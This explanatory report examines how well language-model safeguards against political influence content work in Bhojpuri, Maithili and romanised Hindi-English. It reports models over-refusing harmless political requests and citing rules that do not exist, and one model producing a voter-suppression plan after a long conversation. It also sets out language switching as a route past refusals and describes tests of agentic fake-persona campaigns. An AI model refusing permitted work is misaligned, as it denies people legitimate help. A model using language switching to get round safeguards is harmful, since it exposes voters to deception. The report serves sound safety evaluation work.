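# Political persuasion safeguards in language models for low-resource Indian languages

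## Bhojpuri, Maithili, mixed Hindi-English and how model safeguards work

A political persuasion safeguard is any measure that stops a language model from producing political influence content its developer forbids, such as a false notice about when to vote or many invented supporters. It is unclear whether these safeguards work equally well in every language. This question is important in northern and eastern India, where Bhojpuri and Maithili have about 64 million speakers combined but very little digital text, and where many people type a mix of Hindi and English in Latin letters.

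Suppose a campaign worker in Bihar asks a chatbot in English for a WhatsApp message falsely telling a rival's supporters that polling has moved to Thursday. The model refuses. The worker then tries Hindi, Bhojpuri and the Hindi-English mix that everyone in the office uses on their phones. The false claim is *matdan ab guruvar ko hoga* in Hindi, *matdan ab biyaphe ke hoi* in Bhojpuri and *voting ab Thursday ko hogi* in the mix. The developer's rule forbids all four versions, but the model won't necessarily refuse them all. Safety transfer is the degree to which refusals that a model learned mainly from English examples also appear in other languages.

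*Inspect India Evals* (2026), a set of tests for models used in India, comes close to this design. One of its modules tests whether a model refuses the same 50 harmful prompts in English, Hindi, Tamil, Telugu and Bengali. The prompts cover cybercrime, violence, fraud, drug synthesis and child exploitation, but not elections, and the module does not include Bhojpuri or Maithili.

### Two languages and the label "Hindi"

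Bhojpuri is spoken mainly in western Bihar, eastern Uttar Pradesh, north-western Jharkhand and the adjoining plains of Nepal. Maithili is spoken further east, in northern and eastern Bihar, a corner of Jharkhand and the neighbouring part of Nepal. Writers of both languages now use Devanagari, the script of Hindi, although Bhojpuri once used Kaithi and Maithili used Tirhuta. *Language* (Office of the Registrar General, India, 2018) reports that in the 2011 census 50.6 million people in India named Bhojpuri as their mother tongue and 13.6 million were counted in the Maithili group. The Bhojpuri figure is probably low, since some speakers, especially educated ones, give their mother tongue as Hindi.

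Maithili has fewer speakers than Bhojpuri but stronger legal status. It has been in the Eighth Schedule of the Indian Constitution, which lists 22 recognised languages, since 7 January 2004, while Bhojpuri has never been included. When a member of parliament asked why, the Ministry of Home Affairs replied in *Languages in Eighth Schedule* (2021) that two committees had tried and failed to settle criteria for inclusion, and that it could not set a time-frame without them.

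The census counts Bhojpuri under Hindi. Enumerators record the mother tongue each person names, which in 2011 produced 19,569 different answers. Officials reduced these to 1,369 mother tongues and grouped the larger ones under 121 languages. *Anuvani-LID* (2026), a paper on identifying spoken Indian languages, counts 56 mother tongues within Hindi's official total of 528 million speakers. Only 322 million people answered "Hindi", and Bhojpuri speakers make up almost a tenth of the 528 million.

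The census listed Maithili under the same heading until 1991. The number of recorded speakers then rose 57 percent, from 7.8 million in 1991 to 12.2 million in 2001, while India's population grew by less than a quarter. Births can't account for so large a rise, so either more people began to name Maithili as their language or officials classified the answers differently. In both cases, the census figures depend on how people's speech was labelled as well as on what they spoke.

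Linguists mostly classify these languages differently. *Linguistic Resources for Bhojpuri, Magahi and Maithili* (2020) places the three languages on one branch with Bengali, Assamese and Odia, and puts Hindi in a different sub-family. Yet *Development of a Dataset and a Deep Learning Baseline Named Entity Recognizer* (2020), which is also about building tools for these languages, describes Bhojpuri as a "sub-language" of Hindi.

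The legal list affects which languages get training data. In *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), NVIDIA and the Indian research group AI4Bharat released about 2.8 trillion tokens (word fragments) of training text, machine-translated from English documents into the 22 languages of the Eighth Schedule. The data therefore includes Maithili but not Bhojpuri, which has nearly four times as many speakers.

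Anyone who gathers training text from the web needs a language identifier, a program that guesses which language a passage is in, but these programs can missort text in closely related languages. *Automatic Identification of Closely-related Indian Languages* (2018) reported a classifier that confused Bhojpuri and Magahi with each other and mistook Hindi for Awadhi. Verb endings usually distinguish these languages, and the classifier made mistakes when a sentence had no verb or used a verb form shared with a neighbouring language. In the false polling notice above, the first two words are the same in Hindi and Bhojpuri, and the verb ending is one of the few clues to which language it is.

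That experiment is old, but the difficulty remains. *OpenLID-v3* (Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues, 2026) found that current language identifiers still let text from related languages into small-language collections, and that combining several identifiers makes the collections cleaner but discards much of the small-language text. The study covered European languages, so applying its findings to Bhojpuri is an inference, though a fairly safe one. There is direct evidence for Maithili in speech, where the *Anuvani-LID* system labelled 4.7 percent of Hindi clips as Maithili and 2.0 percent of Maithili clips as Hindi.

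### Mixing languages and switching alphabets

Code-mixed text mixes two languages within a sentence or message. A typical example from *COMI-LINGUA* (2025), a dataset of 376,000 annotated Hindi-English items, begins "Kal mujhe ऑफिस जाना hai" ("I have to go to the office tomorrow") and then switches to English to warn about the traffic. The alphabet does not always match the language, since the English words *office* and *traffic* are written in Devanagari and the Hindi words *kal mujhe* are in Latin letters.

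Romanised text is an Indian language written in Latin letters. People often romanise when they mix languages, but a message can also be pure Hindi and fully romanised, like *aap kaise hain* ("how are you"). In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) studied WhatsApp messages that mothers and carers sent to an Indian maternal health organisation and found that 83 percent of the Hindi ones were in Latin script. Hindi-speaking annotators for *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026) described Latin letters as the dominant way of writing mixed Hindi and English informally.

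Romanised Hindi has no standard spelling. *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* (2025) lists *sampuran* and *sumpoorn*, both found in use, as spellings of the same word. It also notes that Hindi and Urdu are easy to distinguish in their own scripts but very hard to tell apart in Latin script. Khullar and colleagues asked several models to sort the health messages by urgency, and all of them did worst on romanised text. When the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the romanised messages in their native scripts, the score of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, rose from 70.5 to 78.0 percent. That almost exactly matched its score on messages users had written in native script, so the difficulty evidently did not come from the messages' content.

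### What "low-resource" means

A low-resource language has little digital text and few labelled datasets, however many people speak it. *INDICPARAM* (Maheshwari, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a set of exam questions in eleven Indian languages, reports how many words each language has in FineWeb2, a large public collection of cleaned web text. The last column below gives the number of words per speaker.

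| Language | Words in FineWeb2 (millions) | Speakers (millions) | Words per speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nepali | 1,642.9 | 19.4 | 85 |
| Marathi | 1,541.2 | 99.1 | 16 |
| Gujarati | 934.1 | 60.3 | 15 |
| Odia | 333.8 | 42.6 | 8 |
| Maithili | 14.0 | 14.3 | 1 |
| Santali | 0.8 | 7.7 | 0.1 |

Nepali and Maithili are neighbouring languages with speaker numbers of the same order of magnitude, but Nepali has over a hundred times as much text. Nepali is also the official language of a country, with newspapers and ministries that use it. Maheshwari and colleagues call the first four languages in the table low-resource and put Maithili among the "extremely low-resource" ones.

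The table does not include Bhojpuri. The closest entry is Rajasthani, which the census also classifies under Hindi. The table lists 25.8 million Rajasthani speakers but gives no word count.

*MaiBERT* (2025) describes one of the largest public collections of Maithili text, with a little over a million sentences averaging 17 words, or roughly 17 million words. *FineWeb2* (2025) reports 11.2 billion words of Hindi in the collection it introduced. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat put its English counterpart, FineWeb, at over 14 trillion words, roughly a million for each word of Maithili. Their own translated corpus should narrow the gap in volume for Maithili, but it won't include what Maithili speakers write to each other at election time, because every document in it was translated from English.

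### The layers of a safeguard

Developers stack several defences, and language gets into each of them by a different route.

The deepest safeguard is refusal training. A model first learns to predict the next word from a large amount of text, and at that stage it will continue a false polling notice as readily as any other text. The developer then trains it on example conversations in which an assistant refuses forbidden requests and helps with permitted ones, adjusting the model's internal weights to make such answers more likely. In the next step, preference training, raters, who may be people or other models, choose the better of two answers to the same request, and the developer adjusts the model further to favour the kind of answer they choose.

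If nearly all of a model's safety training examples are in English, refusing a request in Bhojpuri depends on the model treating it as the same kind of request as the English ones. Hindi may well help the model make that connection, since it shares a script and vocabulary with Bhojpuri, but this is a conjecture that needs testing. There is some evidence that models handle mixed text poorly. In *Indi-RomCoM* (2026), a benchmark of instructions that mix English with romanised Indian languages, most models scored below 50 percent at spotting toxic content, and the paper attributes this to safety data that is mostly English. Spotting harmful content is a different task from declining to produce it, but a model that fails to recognise a harmful request has little basis for refusing it.

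The next safeguard is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before the user's message. A firm running a voter-information service might use it to forbid the model from drafting campaign messages. The firm will often write this rule in English even if its users write in Bhojpuri, so the model has to apply an English rule to a Bhojpuri request. Any examples of banned phrases in the prompt will also be in English.

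A guard classifier is a separate model that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe so that a service can block the unsafe ones. It needs its own labelled examples in every language it is meant to cover. *IndicGuard* (2026) describes a guard classifier for eleven languages and scores it separately on users' prompts and models' responses. One version correctly labelled 87 percent of English prompts, 84 percent of Hindi prompts and 82 percent of prompts across all its languages. Its accuracy varied more on responses, at 87 percent for English, 81 percent for Hindi and 78 percent overall. A service that identifies the language first to choose a guard can also fail by mistaking Bhojpuri for Hindi and using the Hindi guard.

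Account monitoring looks for patterns across an account's activity, such as hundreds of near-identical posts in the voices of different invented people, and the developer can suspend the account. Timing and volume look the same in any language, so poor language coverage affects this safeguard least. But deciding whether Bhojpuri posts are a deceptive campaign or ordinary marketing still requires a reviewer or classifier that can read Bhojpuri.

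Anyone who downloads a model's weights and runs the model on their own machine gets only one of these layers, the refusal training, without the developer's system prompt, guard or monitoring.

### How researchers measure refusals

The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines, and it means little unless researchers report it separately for harmful and harmless requests. Declining a harmless request is called over-refusal. Adversarial prompts are worded to get past a model's safeguards, and the attack success rate is the share of them that draw a response judged harmful. Researchers often use a model judge, a language model that scores another model's answers, because it is hard to hire people who can read thousands of answers in Maithili.

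An invented example shows how the four fit together. A tester writes 100 adversarial requests for false polling notices, each framed as film dialogue, and 100 harmless questions about how to register to vote. In English, the model declines 90 of the adversarial requests and 4 of the harmless questions, so its refusal rate on harmful requests is 90 percent and its over-refusal rate is 4 percent. A model judge reads the answers to the other 10 adversarial requests and marks 8 as harmful, for an attack success rate of 8 percent. When the tester repeats the test in Bhojpuri, the model declines 70 harmful requests and 15 harmless ones. The judge marks 12 of the 30 answers to harmful requests as harmful and 18 as muddled or beside the point. By the judge's marks, the attack success rate has risen by only 4 points, although the refusal rate has fallen by 20. A Bhojpuri speaker then reads the same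 30 answers and finds that 20 of them would mislead a voter. The true attack success rate was therefore 20 percent, and the judge had wrongly marked 8 harmful answers as muddled or beside the point.

Models differ in whether they refuse more harmful prompts in English or in an Indian language. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) found that Qwen3-32B declined 81 percent of harmful prompts in English and 64 percent in Kannada, a language of southern India, when the surrounding text suggested ordinary use. Google's Gemma-3-27B declined 72 percent in English and 93 percent in Kannada. Telling Qwen3 outright that it was being tested raised its Kannada rate to 89 percent, so refusal rates measured in a laboratory may overstate how often a model refuses in ordinary use.

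*IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, found that a Mistral model refused 61.6 percent of harmless prompts in Punjabi. With over-refusal this common, a high refusal rate on harmful prompts would be weak evidence that the model's safeguards work well.

*The Invisible Gap* (Sharma, Meesala and colleagues, 2026) compared a model judge, Claude Opus 4.8, with native speakers on 72 romanised answers in Hindi, Telugu and Kannada. The judge's scores differed from the native speakers' by about 4 points out of 12 on average, and it gave one answer 10.4 where the native speaker gave 3. The scores were for writing quality, and each language had only one reader, so the size of the error may not carry over to judgments of harm. However, all three languages have far more text online than Maithili does.

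## What developers forbid in political campaigning and how they test it

The false polling notice in the earlier example breaks the rules of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Most requests that a campaign office in Bihar might make are less clear-cut, such as those for a speech, a slogan, a leaflet in Bhojpuri or fifty versions of one appeal for fifty villages. Whether a model should refuse them depends on which company built it and which year's policy applies. Researchers therefore need to establish what a safeguard should stop before they can judge whether it is weaker in Bhojpuri.

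### From a ban on campaigning to a ban on deception

In January 2024 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, barred people from building applications for political campaigning and lobbying, saying it did not yet know how effective its tools might be for personalised persuasion. Anthropic, which makes Claude, already forbade businesses to create targeted campaigns aimed at elections or referendums. Its *Preparing for global elections in 2024* (2024) presented the rule as caution about a new technology. Under the rule, for example, candidates could not use Claude to build chatbots that impersonated them.

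The ban widened in June 2024, when Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) began forbidding users to "promote or advocate for a particular political candidate, party, issue or position". Read literally, that covered an honest leaflet asking for a new bridge. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) counted about 100 election-related enforcement actions worldwide over the year, ranging from warnings to account bans. Most of the violations concerned political campaigning, but Anthropic did not say how many involved deception.

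In August 2025 Anthropic dropped the blanket ban after users said it had hindered policy research, civic education and political writing (*Usage policy update*, 2025). From 15 September 2025 it forbade only political uses that were deceptive, disrupted democratic processes or targeted voters. A year later it also loosened the rule on targeting. Rijo's *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (2026) points out that the version in force since 12 November 2026 no longer bans all personalised vote targeting by campaigns.

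The remaining rules mostly concern honesty. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids false or misleading information about candidates, parties and voting procedures, and content that suppresses turnout through deception or intimidation. It also bans fake personas that mislead people about how widely a view is held, concealed sponsorship of political messages, and automated messages to voters at scale that hide their artificial origin. Selling a tool for running such a campaign also breaks the policy. A party worker may therefore ask Claude for a fierce leaflet against a sitting member of the state assembly, as long as its claims are true and the party does not hide its role.

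Some of these rules used to be in separate sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) brought them together after the company found state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, still prohibit political campaigning, lobbying, election interference and "demobilization", which means discouraging people from voting. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, a help page, defines campaigning narrowly, as scaled messaging for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A campaign may use ChatGPT to draft a speech or talking points that a person will deliver, to brainstorm slogans and to summarise polls. It may not use ChatGPT to produce campaign texts, emails or social media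 posts, to decide which voters should receive which message, or to run a public chatbot. OpenAI also forbids messages written for particular groups of voters, even if a human checks each one before sending it.

OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) lists translation among the tasks that campaigns may do, so a candidate can have a speech translated into Bhojpuri. But the help page also forbids workflows that adapt scaled messages, which seems to rule out translating a party's mass WhatsApp appeal into Maithili.

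A model also usually has no information about how many people will receive a message. A request for one WhatsApp message looks the same whether the user plans to send it to a cousin or to a whole constituency. OpenAI's rule on honest campaigning must therefore depend more on account monitoring than on refusals, which fits what the company has said about its methods. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would stop assessing its models before release for the risk that they could persuade or manipulate people, and would rely instead on its terms of service and on monitoring after release. If ChatGPT readily writes an honest campaign message in Bhojpuri, that is therefore weak evidence that a safeguard has failed.

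Google and Meta are closer to Anthropic's present position, and neither bans honest campaigning. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, as revised in December 2024, forbids deceptive impersonation and misleading claims about governmental or democratic processes where the purpose is to deceive. Meta's 2025 policy for Llama 4, a family of models whose weights anyone can download, has no separate rule for elections but forbids disinformation and passing off the model's output as human.

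In March 2024, ahead of India's general election, Google began blocking its Gemini chatbot from answering election questions in India. A year later, Gemini was still declining many questions about elections and political figures. A blanket restriction like this causes over-refusal, because it also blocks harmless questions, such as a first-time voter asking how to register.

The move from banning campaigning to banning deception probably makes a model's language ability more important. A model can enforce a ban on campaigning if it recognises a party's name and a request for votes. To enforce a ban on deception, it has to judge whether a claim is false or a speaker is made up. In a village council election in Bihar, the facts needed to check this may barely exist online in any language. This is an inference from the wording of the rules, since neither company has published a test of it.

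### What the persuasion experiments found

OpenAI justified its original ban by citing uncertainty about persuasion. Two large studies published in December 2025 have reduced that uncertainty. Both measured how far people's views moved after a conversation with a model that argued for one side.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. Conversation with a model was roughly 40 to 50 percent more persuasive than a short written message. The most persuasive system the team built moved opinion by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 26 points among people who were initially opposed.

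In the same study, extra training for persuasion raised a model's effect by as much as 51 percent, and a better prompt raised it by as much as 27 percent. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point on average. The most effective approach was to pack the conversation with factual claims, but the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

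Lin and colleagues studied real elections in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025). In the 2024 US presidential race, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, while a model arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. Effects on opposition voters were much larger in Canada and Poland, at around 10 points. In this study too, the models persuaded mainly with factual claims and evidence, some of which were wrong. In all three countries, the models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

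Neither study used an Indian language. The language furthest from English in either study was Polish, which has plenty of text online. If persuasion depends on producing many specific claims fluently, a model that is poor at Maithili may well persuade less in it, but nobody has measured this.

The findings give some support to OpenAI's ban on public campaign chatbots, since both teams tested chatbots that persuade voters. They also make Anthropic's retreat from its ban on personalised targeting look less risky than it might have seemed in 2024, at least in terms of persuasion. The loss of accuracy suggests that a campaign that asks only for the most persuasive case may also get false statements. A rule against deception would then cover the output even though the request looked innocent.

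All of this concerns conversation, but many of the harms the policies describe do not depend on changing anyone's mind through argument. For example, a voter who believes a false polling date may miss the vote, whatever they think of the candidates.

### Three classes of request

The companies forbid different things, so testing them all against a single list of "harmful political prompts" would misjudge at least one of them. Sorting requests into three classes is more useful.

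OpenAI and Anthropic both allow a good deal of open advocacy for or against a candidate, party or policy, written for someone who will deliver it or stand behind it. A model that refuses to write this permitted advocacy is over-refusing. Both companies forbid deception, which covers false information about voting, invented supporters, forged statements by real people, and messages that hide who is behind them.

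In the disputed cases between them, the policies differ or the answer depends on facts missing from the request. The table applies the two companies' current rules to requests that a campaign office in Bihar might make.

| Request | Class | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rally speech in Bhojpuri for the candidate to read | Permitted advocacy | Allows | Allows |
| An honest, signed WhatsApp appeal for 10,000 voters | Disputed | Allows | Forbids as scaled messaging |
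| Separate honest appeals to voters of different castes | Disputed | Has no specific ban; forbids promoting discrimination | Forbids as segmented messaging |
| Automatic replies to voters, with no mention of disclosure | Disputed | Forbids if they pass for a human's | Forbids |
| Two hundred comments from invented villagers | Forbidden deception | Forbids | Forbids |
| A notice with a false polling date | Forbidden deception | Forbids | Forbids |

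Targeting by caste or religion is the hardest of the disputed cases, and the one most specific to India. Anthropic's current rule against discrimination lists caste as a protected attribute. The 2024 version listed religion but covered caste only through a closing phrase about other identifying traits. However, an appeal to voters of one caste does not necessarily promote discrimination against another. It might promise hostel places for students from a disadvantaged group, as Indian parties openly do. Another appeal might hint that a neighbouring caste has been taking those places. The two messages can share most of their words, and the difference may lie in a local nickname or proverb that rarely appears in a model's training text.

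OpenAI avoids that judgement by forbidding all segmented campaign messages. It also prohibits using its tools to infer sensitive attributes about individuals, so a campaign may not ask ChatGPT to guess voters' castes from their surnames. Anthropic's narrower rule forbids inferring traits such as political opinions or religious beliefs from biometric data, so it would not cover a list of names.

Undisclosed automation is in the disputed class for a different reason. Both companies forbid bots that pass for people, but the text of a reply is the same whether a volunteer or a program sends it, and testers can seldom tell from the request which it will be. If they marked every helpful answer to such a request as a failure, they would count many ordinary uses as violations.

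A comparison between English and Bhojpuri should therefore draw its harmful requests from the deception that developers forbid and its harmless requests from the advocacy they permit. Disputed cases are worth reporting separately, because a difference between languages would show inconsistent treatment even where people disagree about the right answer.

### Anthropic's election tests

Anthropic has published the most detailed results, and it separates harmful from legitimate requests in nearly the same way as the classes above. *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) describes a set of 600 single prompts. Half are harmful, such as attempts to generate election misinformation, and half are legitimate, including requests to create campaign content, which Anthropic's 2024 policy would have forbidden. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to 100 percent of the prompts and Claude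 Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8 percent, or all but one if Anthropic ran each prompt once.

Scores this high show that the models handle plain requests well, but the test can barely distinguish one model from another. The second, harder test simulated conversations in which someone tries to build an influence operation step by step, with fake personas, fabricated content or deceptive amplification. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94 percent of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90 percent. Anthropic notes that the deployed models also have monitoring and a system prompt, which should reduce the risk further.

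A third test checked whether a model could plan and run a whole campaign by itself. According to a summary, *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, the model works with simulated social media tools on platforms that moderate content and put other obstacles in its way. One scenario is a campaign of fake grassroots activity to suppress voting. With their training and safeguards in place, Anthropic's latest models refused nearly every task. The company also ran the test without safeguards to see what the models could do. In that run, only Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, a more powerful model, completed more than half of the tasks, and Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction.

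Later models have mostly improved on these results. In October, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Haiku 5.5, its small and fast model, responded safely to all 300 harmful prompts and refused 0.33 percent of the legitimate ones. In a further test, another AI model played a user who tried over several messages to get Claude to break the election rules. Haiku 5.5 responded appropriately throughout 99 percent of these conversations through the developer interface and 98 percent on claude.ai. Its predecessor, Haiku 4.5, did so in 93 and 87 percent.

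The 94 percent figure from April and the 99 percent figure from October come from different tests, because Anthropic introduced a new set of multi-turn election conversations with Claude Opus 5. The difference between them therefore can't be read as an improvement. On the new set, Opus 5 produced fewer failed and borderline responses than Opus 4.8. For Haiku, the direct comparison is with Haiku 4.5, and it shows a large improvement.

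Anthropic found that the safety instructions on claude.ai generally strengthened Opus 5's handling of harmful requests. But Haiku 4.5 handled election conversations worse on claude.ai, where it had the standard system prompt, than it did without one. Since a system prompt can evidently make a model's responses worse, testers should check each language with and without one.

Progress has also been uneven. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, across all topics. Models that act on a computer also refuse less than models that only answer questions. Haiku 5.5 refused 82.6 percent of 112 harmful computer tasks, which included spreading harmful content and abuse at scale, and the larger Opus 5.5 refused 79.5 percent. These tasks were not specifically political, but posting from a network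 of fake accounts is a similar kind of task. Anthropic has continued to examine the problem. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the system card for Anthropic's newest models, lists a section on malicious influence campaigns in its contents.

Neither the April nor the October results include the language of the prompts. The April article presents the tests as preparation for the US midterms and other major elections. The example in Anthropic's separate test of political even-handedness is a healthcare request written from both a Democratic and a Republican point of view. English is the most likely main language, though the 600 prompts follow patterns in real use and may include other languages.

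Even if they do, an overall score would reveal little about any one of those languages. Suppose that 15 of the 300 harmful prompts were in Hindi and that a model refused all 300. If the prompts were a fair sample, the full set would suggest, with 95 percent confidence, a true failure rate below about 1 percent, but the Hindi prompts alone would be compatible with a rate as high as 18 percent. The score would provide no direct evidence about a language with no prompts in the set.

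Anthropic tested its models before India's 2024 election, according to its review of that year, but the review gives no scores for India or any Indian language.

The company's figures on actual misuse are also American. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51 percent of US conversations concerned elections or voting, and about 0.002 percent, or 1 in 50,000, contained requests that broke the election rules. The rate suggests that most people who discuss elections with Claude do not intend to deceive anyone. It is weaker evidence about organised operations, since one account can supply text for thousands of posts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes influence operations among the misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

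There has been at least one outside check. In *Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported that, after a prolonged conversation, the older Opus 4.6 produced a plan to discourage Americans from voting. A single case doesn't show how often the safeguards fail, but it suggests that a persistent person may find weaknesses that a simulated user misses.

### The objection from free expression

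Some people worry more about what models refuse to write than about what they agree to write. International human rights law gives political speech particularly strong protection, and a refusal built into a model can carry over into every product built on it. The best evidence for this concern comes from *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content moderation decisions.

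In March 2026 it tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It asked each for political criticism, including a protest flyer and a satirical limerick, aimed at leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities: Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. The other five, Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US, either have no such laws or hardly enforce them. The models refused 14 percent of the requests for flyers and limericks about the permissive places, and 34 percent of those about the restrictive ones.

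The Board sent its requests from Australia, so Australian law alone does not explain the refusals. It also switched off the cloud providers' content filters. Some models justified their refusals with rules that did not seem to exist. They refused to write flyers criticising Xi Jinping or Mohammed bin Salman, citing a general policy against criticising named leaders, but then wrote the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles III.

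India was not in the sample, so assigning it to either group would be a guess. The Board used only English prompts so that differences in language ability would not obscure differences between countries. It did not try to determine why the models behaved as they did, and several of them are no longer current.

These refusals seem to go beyond what the rules require. Anthropic's current policy permits a truthful protest flyer. Such a flyer also seems to fall outside OpenAI's definition of campaigning when it criticises a government without opposing a candidate, a party or a ballot measure. The Board's results are therefore evidence of over-refusal, but do not show that a ban on fake personas or false polling dates suppresses honest speech.

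That reply works for rules against deception, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. One of the Claude models in the study, Opus 4.1, dates from August 2025, when Anthropic's policy still forbade advocacy for any party or position. A model trained under a broad ban may keep refusing after the company narrows the ban. This could explain some refusals, but not why they were more common for Thailand than for Japan.

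The objection is also stronger against OpenAI's ban on scaled messaging, which covers honest messages as well as false ones. A large party can pay people to write in Bhojpuri and Maithili, while an independent candidate may have only a phone. OpenAI answers that the limits give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI, and that campaigns can still use its tools for research, planning and speeches. The persuasion experiments give that answer some support for chatbots, but much less for signed text messages. Anthropic's change of course in 2025 shows that another developer came to see a blanket ban as too restrictive.

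The harmless half of a test in Indian languages therefore needs to include requests for sharp political criticism as well as questions about voter registration. A model could answer every registration question in Maithili and still refuse to help write a rude limerick about the chief minister.

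## The view that safety training transfers poorly to Indian languages

Research on multilingual safety gives good reason to expect weaker refusals in Bhojpuri and Maithili than in English. The argument is that a model learns to refuse mostly from English examples, and that this training carries over less well to languages with less text online. A model that refuses to write a false polling notice in English would then refuse less often in Hindi, and even less often in Maithili.

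This view took hold in 2023, when researchers found that models such as GPT-4 answered many harmful requests in low-resource languages that they refused in English. In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies selected from about 1,500 records and concluded that the gap persists. They attributed it to uneven training text, a shortage of safety examples from the languages themselves, poor transfer of what a model learns about harm, and tests that overlook local culture. Researchers are more likely to publish a safety failure than a test that finds none, so the review may overstate how common the gap is.

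### Few safety examples outside English

English often makes up more than 90 percent of the text that developers use to train and fine-tune a model, according to *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*. If the examples of refusal are also in English, the model may learn partly from their meaning and partly from their wording, and only the meaning carries over to another language. A model can't tell that the Bhojpuri notice *matdan ab biyaphe ke hoi* gives a polling day unless it knows that *biyaphe* means Thursday. A few hundred Bhojpuri examples might teach it to be careful with such messages, but a developer who has none is relying on the English and Hindi examples.

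*Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) offers some evidence that this scarcity matters. After safety training in high-resource languages alone, the small model Qwen3-8B still gave harmful answers to about 6 percent of the prompts in one multilingual test and 23 percent in another. Adding text in lower-resource languages made refusals transfer more consistently.

Developers can get more training examples by translating English ones, but the quality of the translations matters as well as the quantity. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a project in which 40,000 filtered Hindi translations worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. They also report that teaching a model a new language can weaken its existing refusals, even when the new text is harmless. An Indian company that adapts an open model to Bhojpuri could therefore make it less safe while improving its fluency.

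### A weaker link between harm and refusal

A model might answer a harmful request in Maithili because it doesn't detect the harm, or because it detects the harm but still doesn't refuse. The answer looks the same either way, so *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) examines the internals of three small open models from 2024 to find out which happens.

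As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers. Aziz and colleagues averaged these lists over harmful prompts (μ_H) and over harmless ones (μ_N) in ten high-resource languages. They treated the difference between the two averages as a direction that represents harmfulness, v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖. A new prompt with list h has a harmfulness score of h · v, and a high score means the prompt resembles the harmful ones.

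In low-resource languages, the scores still separated harmful from harmless prompts, even in many cases where the model rarely refused. But harmful prompts scored lower than they did in high-resource languages. In an invented example, a model tends to refuse at scores above 5, and harmful prompts average 8 in English and 4 in Maithili, while harmless ones average 1 and 0. The scores separate harmful from harmless prompts in Maithili, but most of the harmful ones score too low to trigger a refusal. When the researchers raised the scores, the models refused more often, and low-resource languages needed a larger increase.

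The study covered 23 languages, but not Bhojpuri or Maithili. The models refused 87.9 percent of harmful prompts in high-resource languages, 78.9 percent in a middle group that includes Hindi, and 43.9 percent in low-resource languages. The low-resource group includes Sinhala, a Sri Lankan language distantly related to Bhojpuri and Maithili. The table gives each model's refusal rate for harmful prompts.

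| Model | English | Hindi | Sinhala |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.5% | 66.3% | 41.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 97.9% | 92.7% | 67.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.7% | 67.0% | 40.9% |

The drop from English to Hindi varies widely by model, from 5 points to 26. The prompts were machine translations of general English safety tests, and all three models are much smaller than those behind the main commercial chatbots.

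Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, used a similar method in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili and got a less encouraging result. They measured how much of the English harmfulness direction reappeared in each language, and found less than 10 percent in every pairing of model and language except Swahili in a Llama model, which had about 27 percent. Some of the figures were slightly negative, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that harm remains detectable in low-resource languages. However, the two studies used different prompts, and Oppong and colleagues took their direction from English alone, while Aziz and colleagues pooled ten languages. Both teams found a weak signal, but they disagree about whether it is strong enough to be useful.

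Safety training may transfer better to Bhojpuri and Maithili because they are close to Hindi, but *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) provides evidence that closeness to a major language helps only sometimes. Qwen2.5-14B complied with 4.9 percent of harmful prompts in English, 24.7 percent in Belarusian, 87.9 percent in Bashkir and 92.0 percent in Tajik. Belarusian is close to Russian and uses the same alphabet. Tajik is close to Persian but is written in Cyrillic, while Persian uses Arabic script, and this difference may have kept Tajik from benefiting.

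If that pattern holds, Maithili in Devanagari would behave more like Belarusian than Tajik, though romanised Maithili might not. This is a guess based on a handful of languages and one model. The percentages also include every answer that isn't a refusal, even those too muddled to help anyone.

### Harms that English data leaves out

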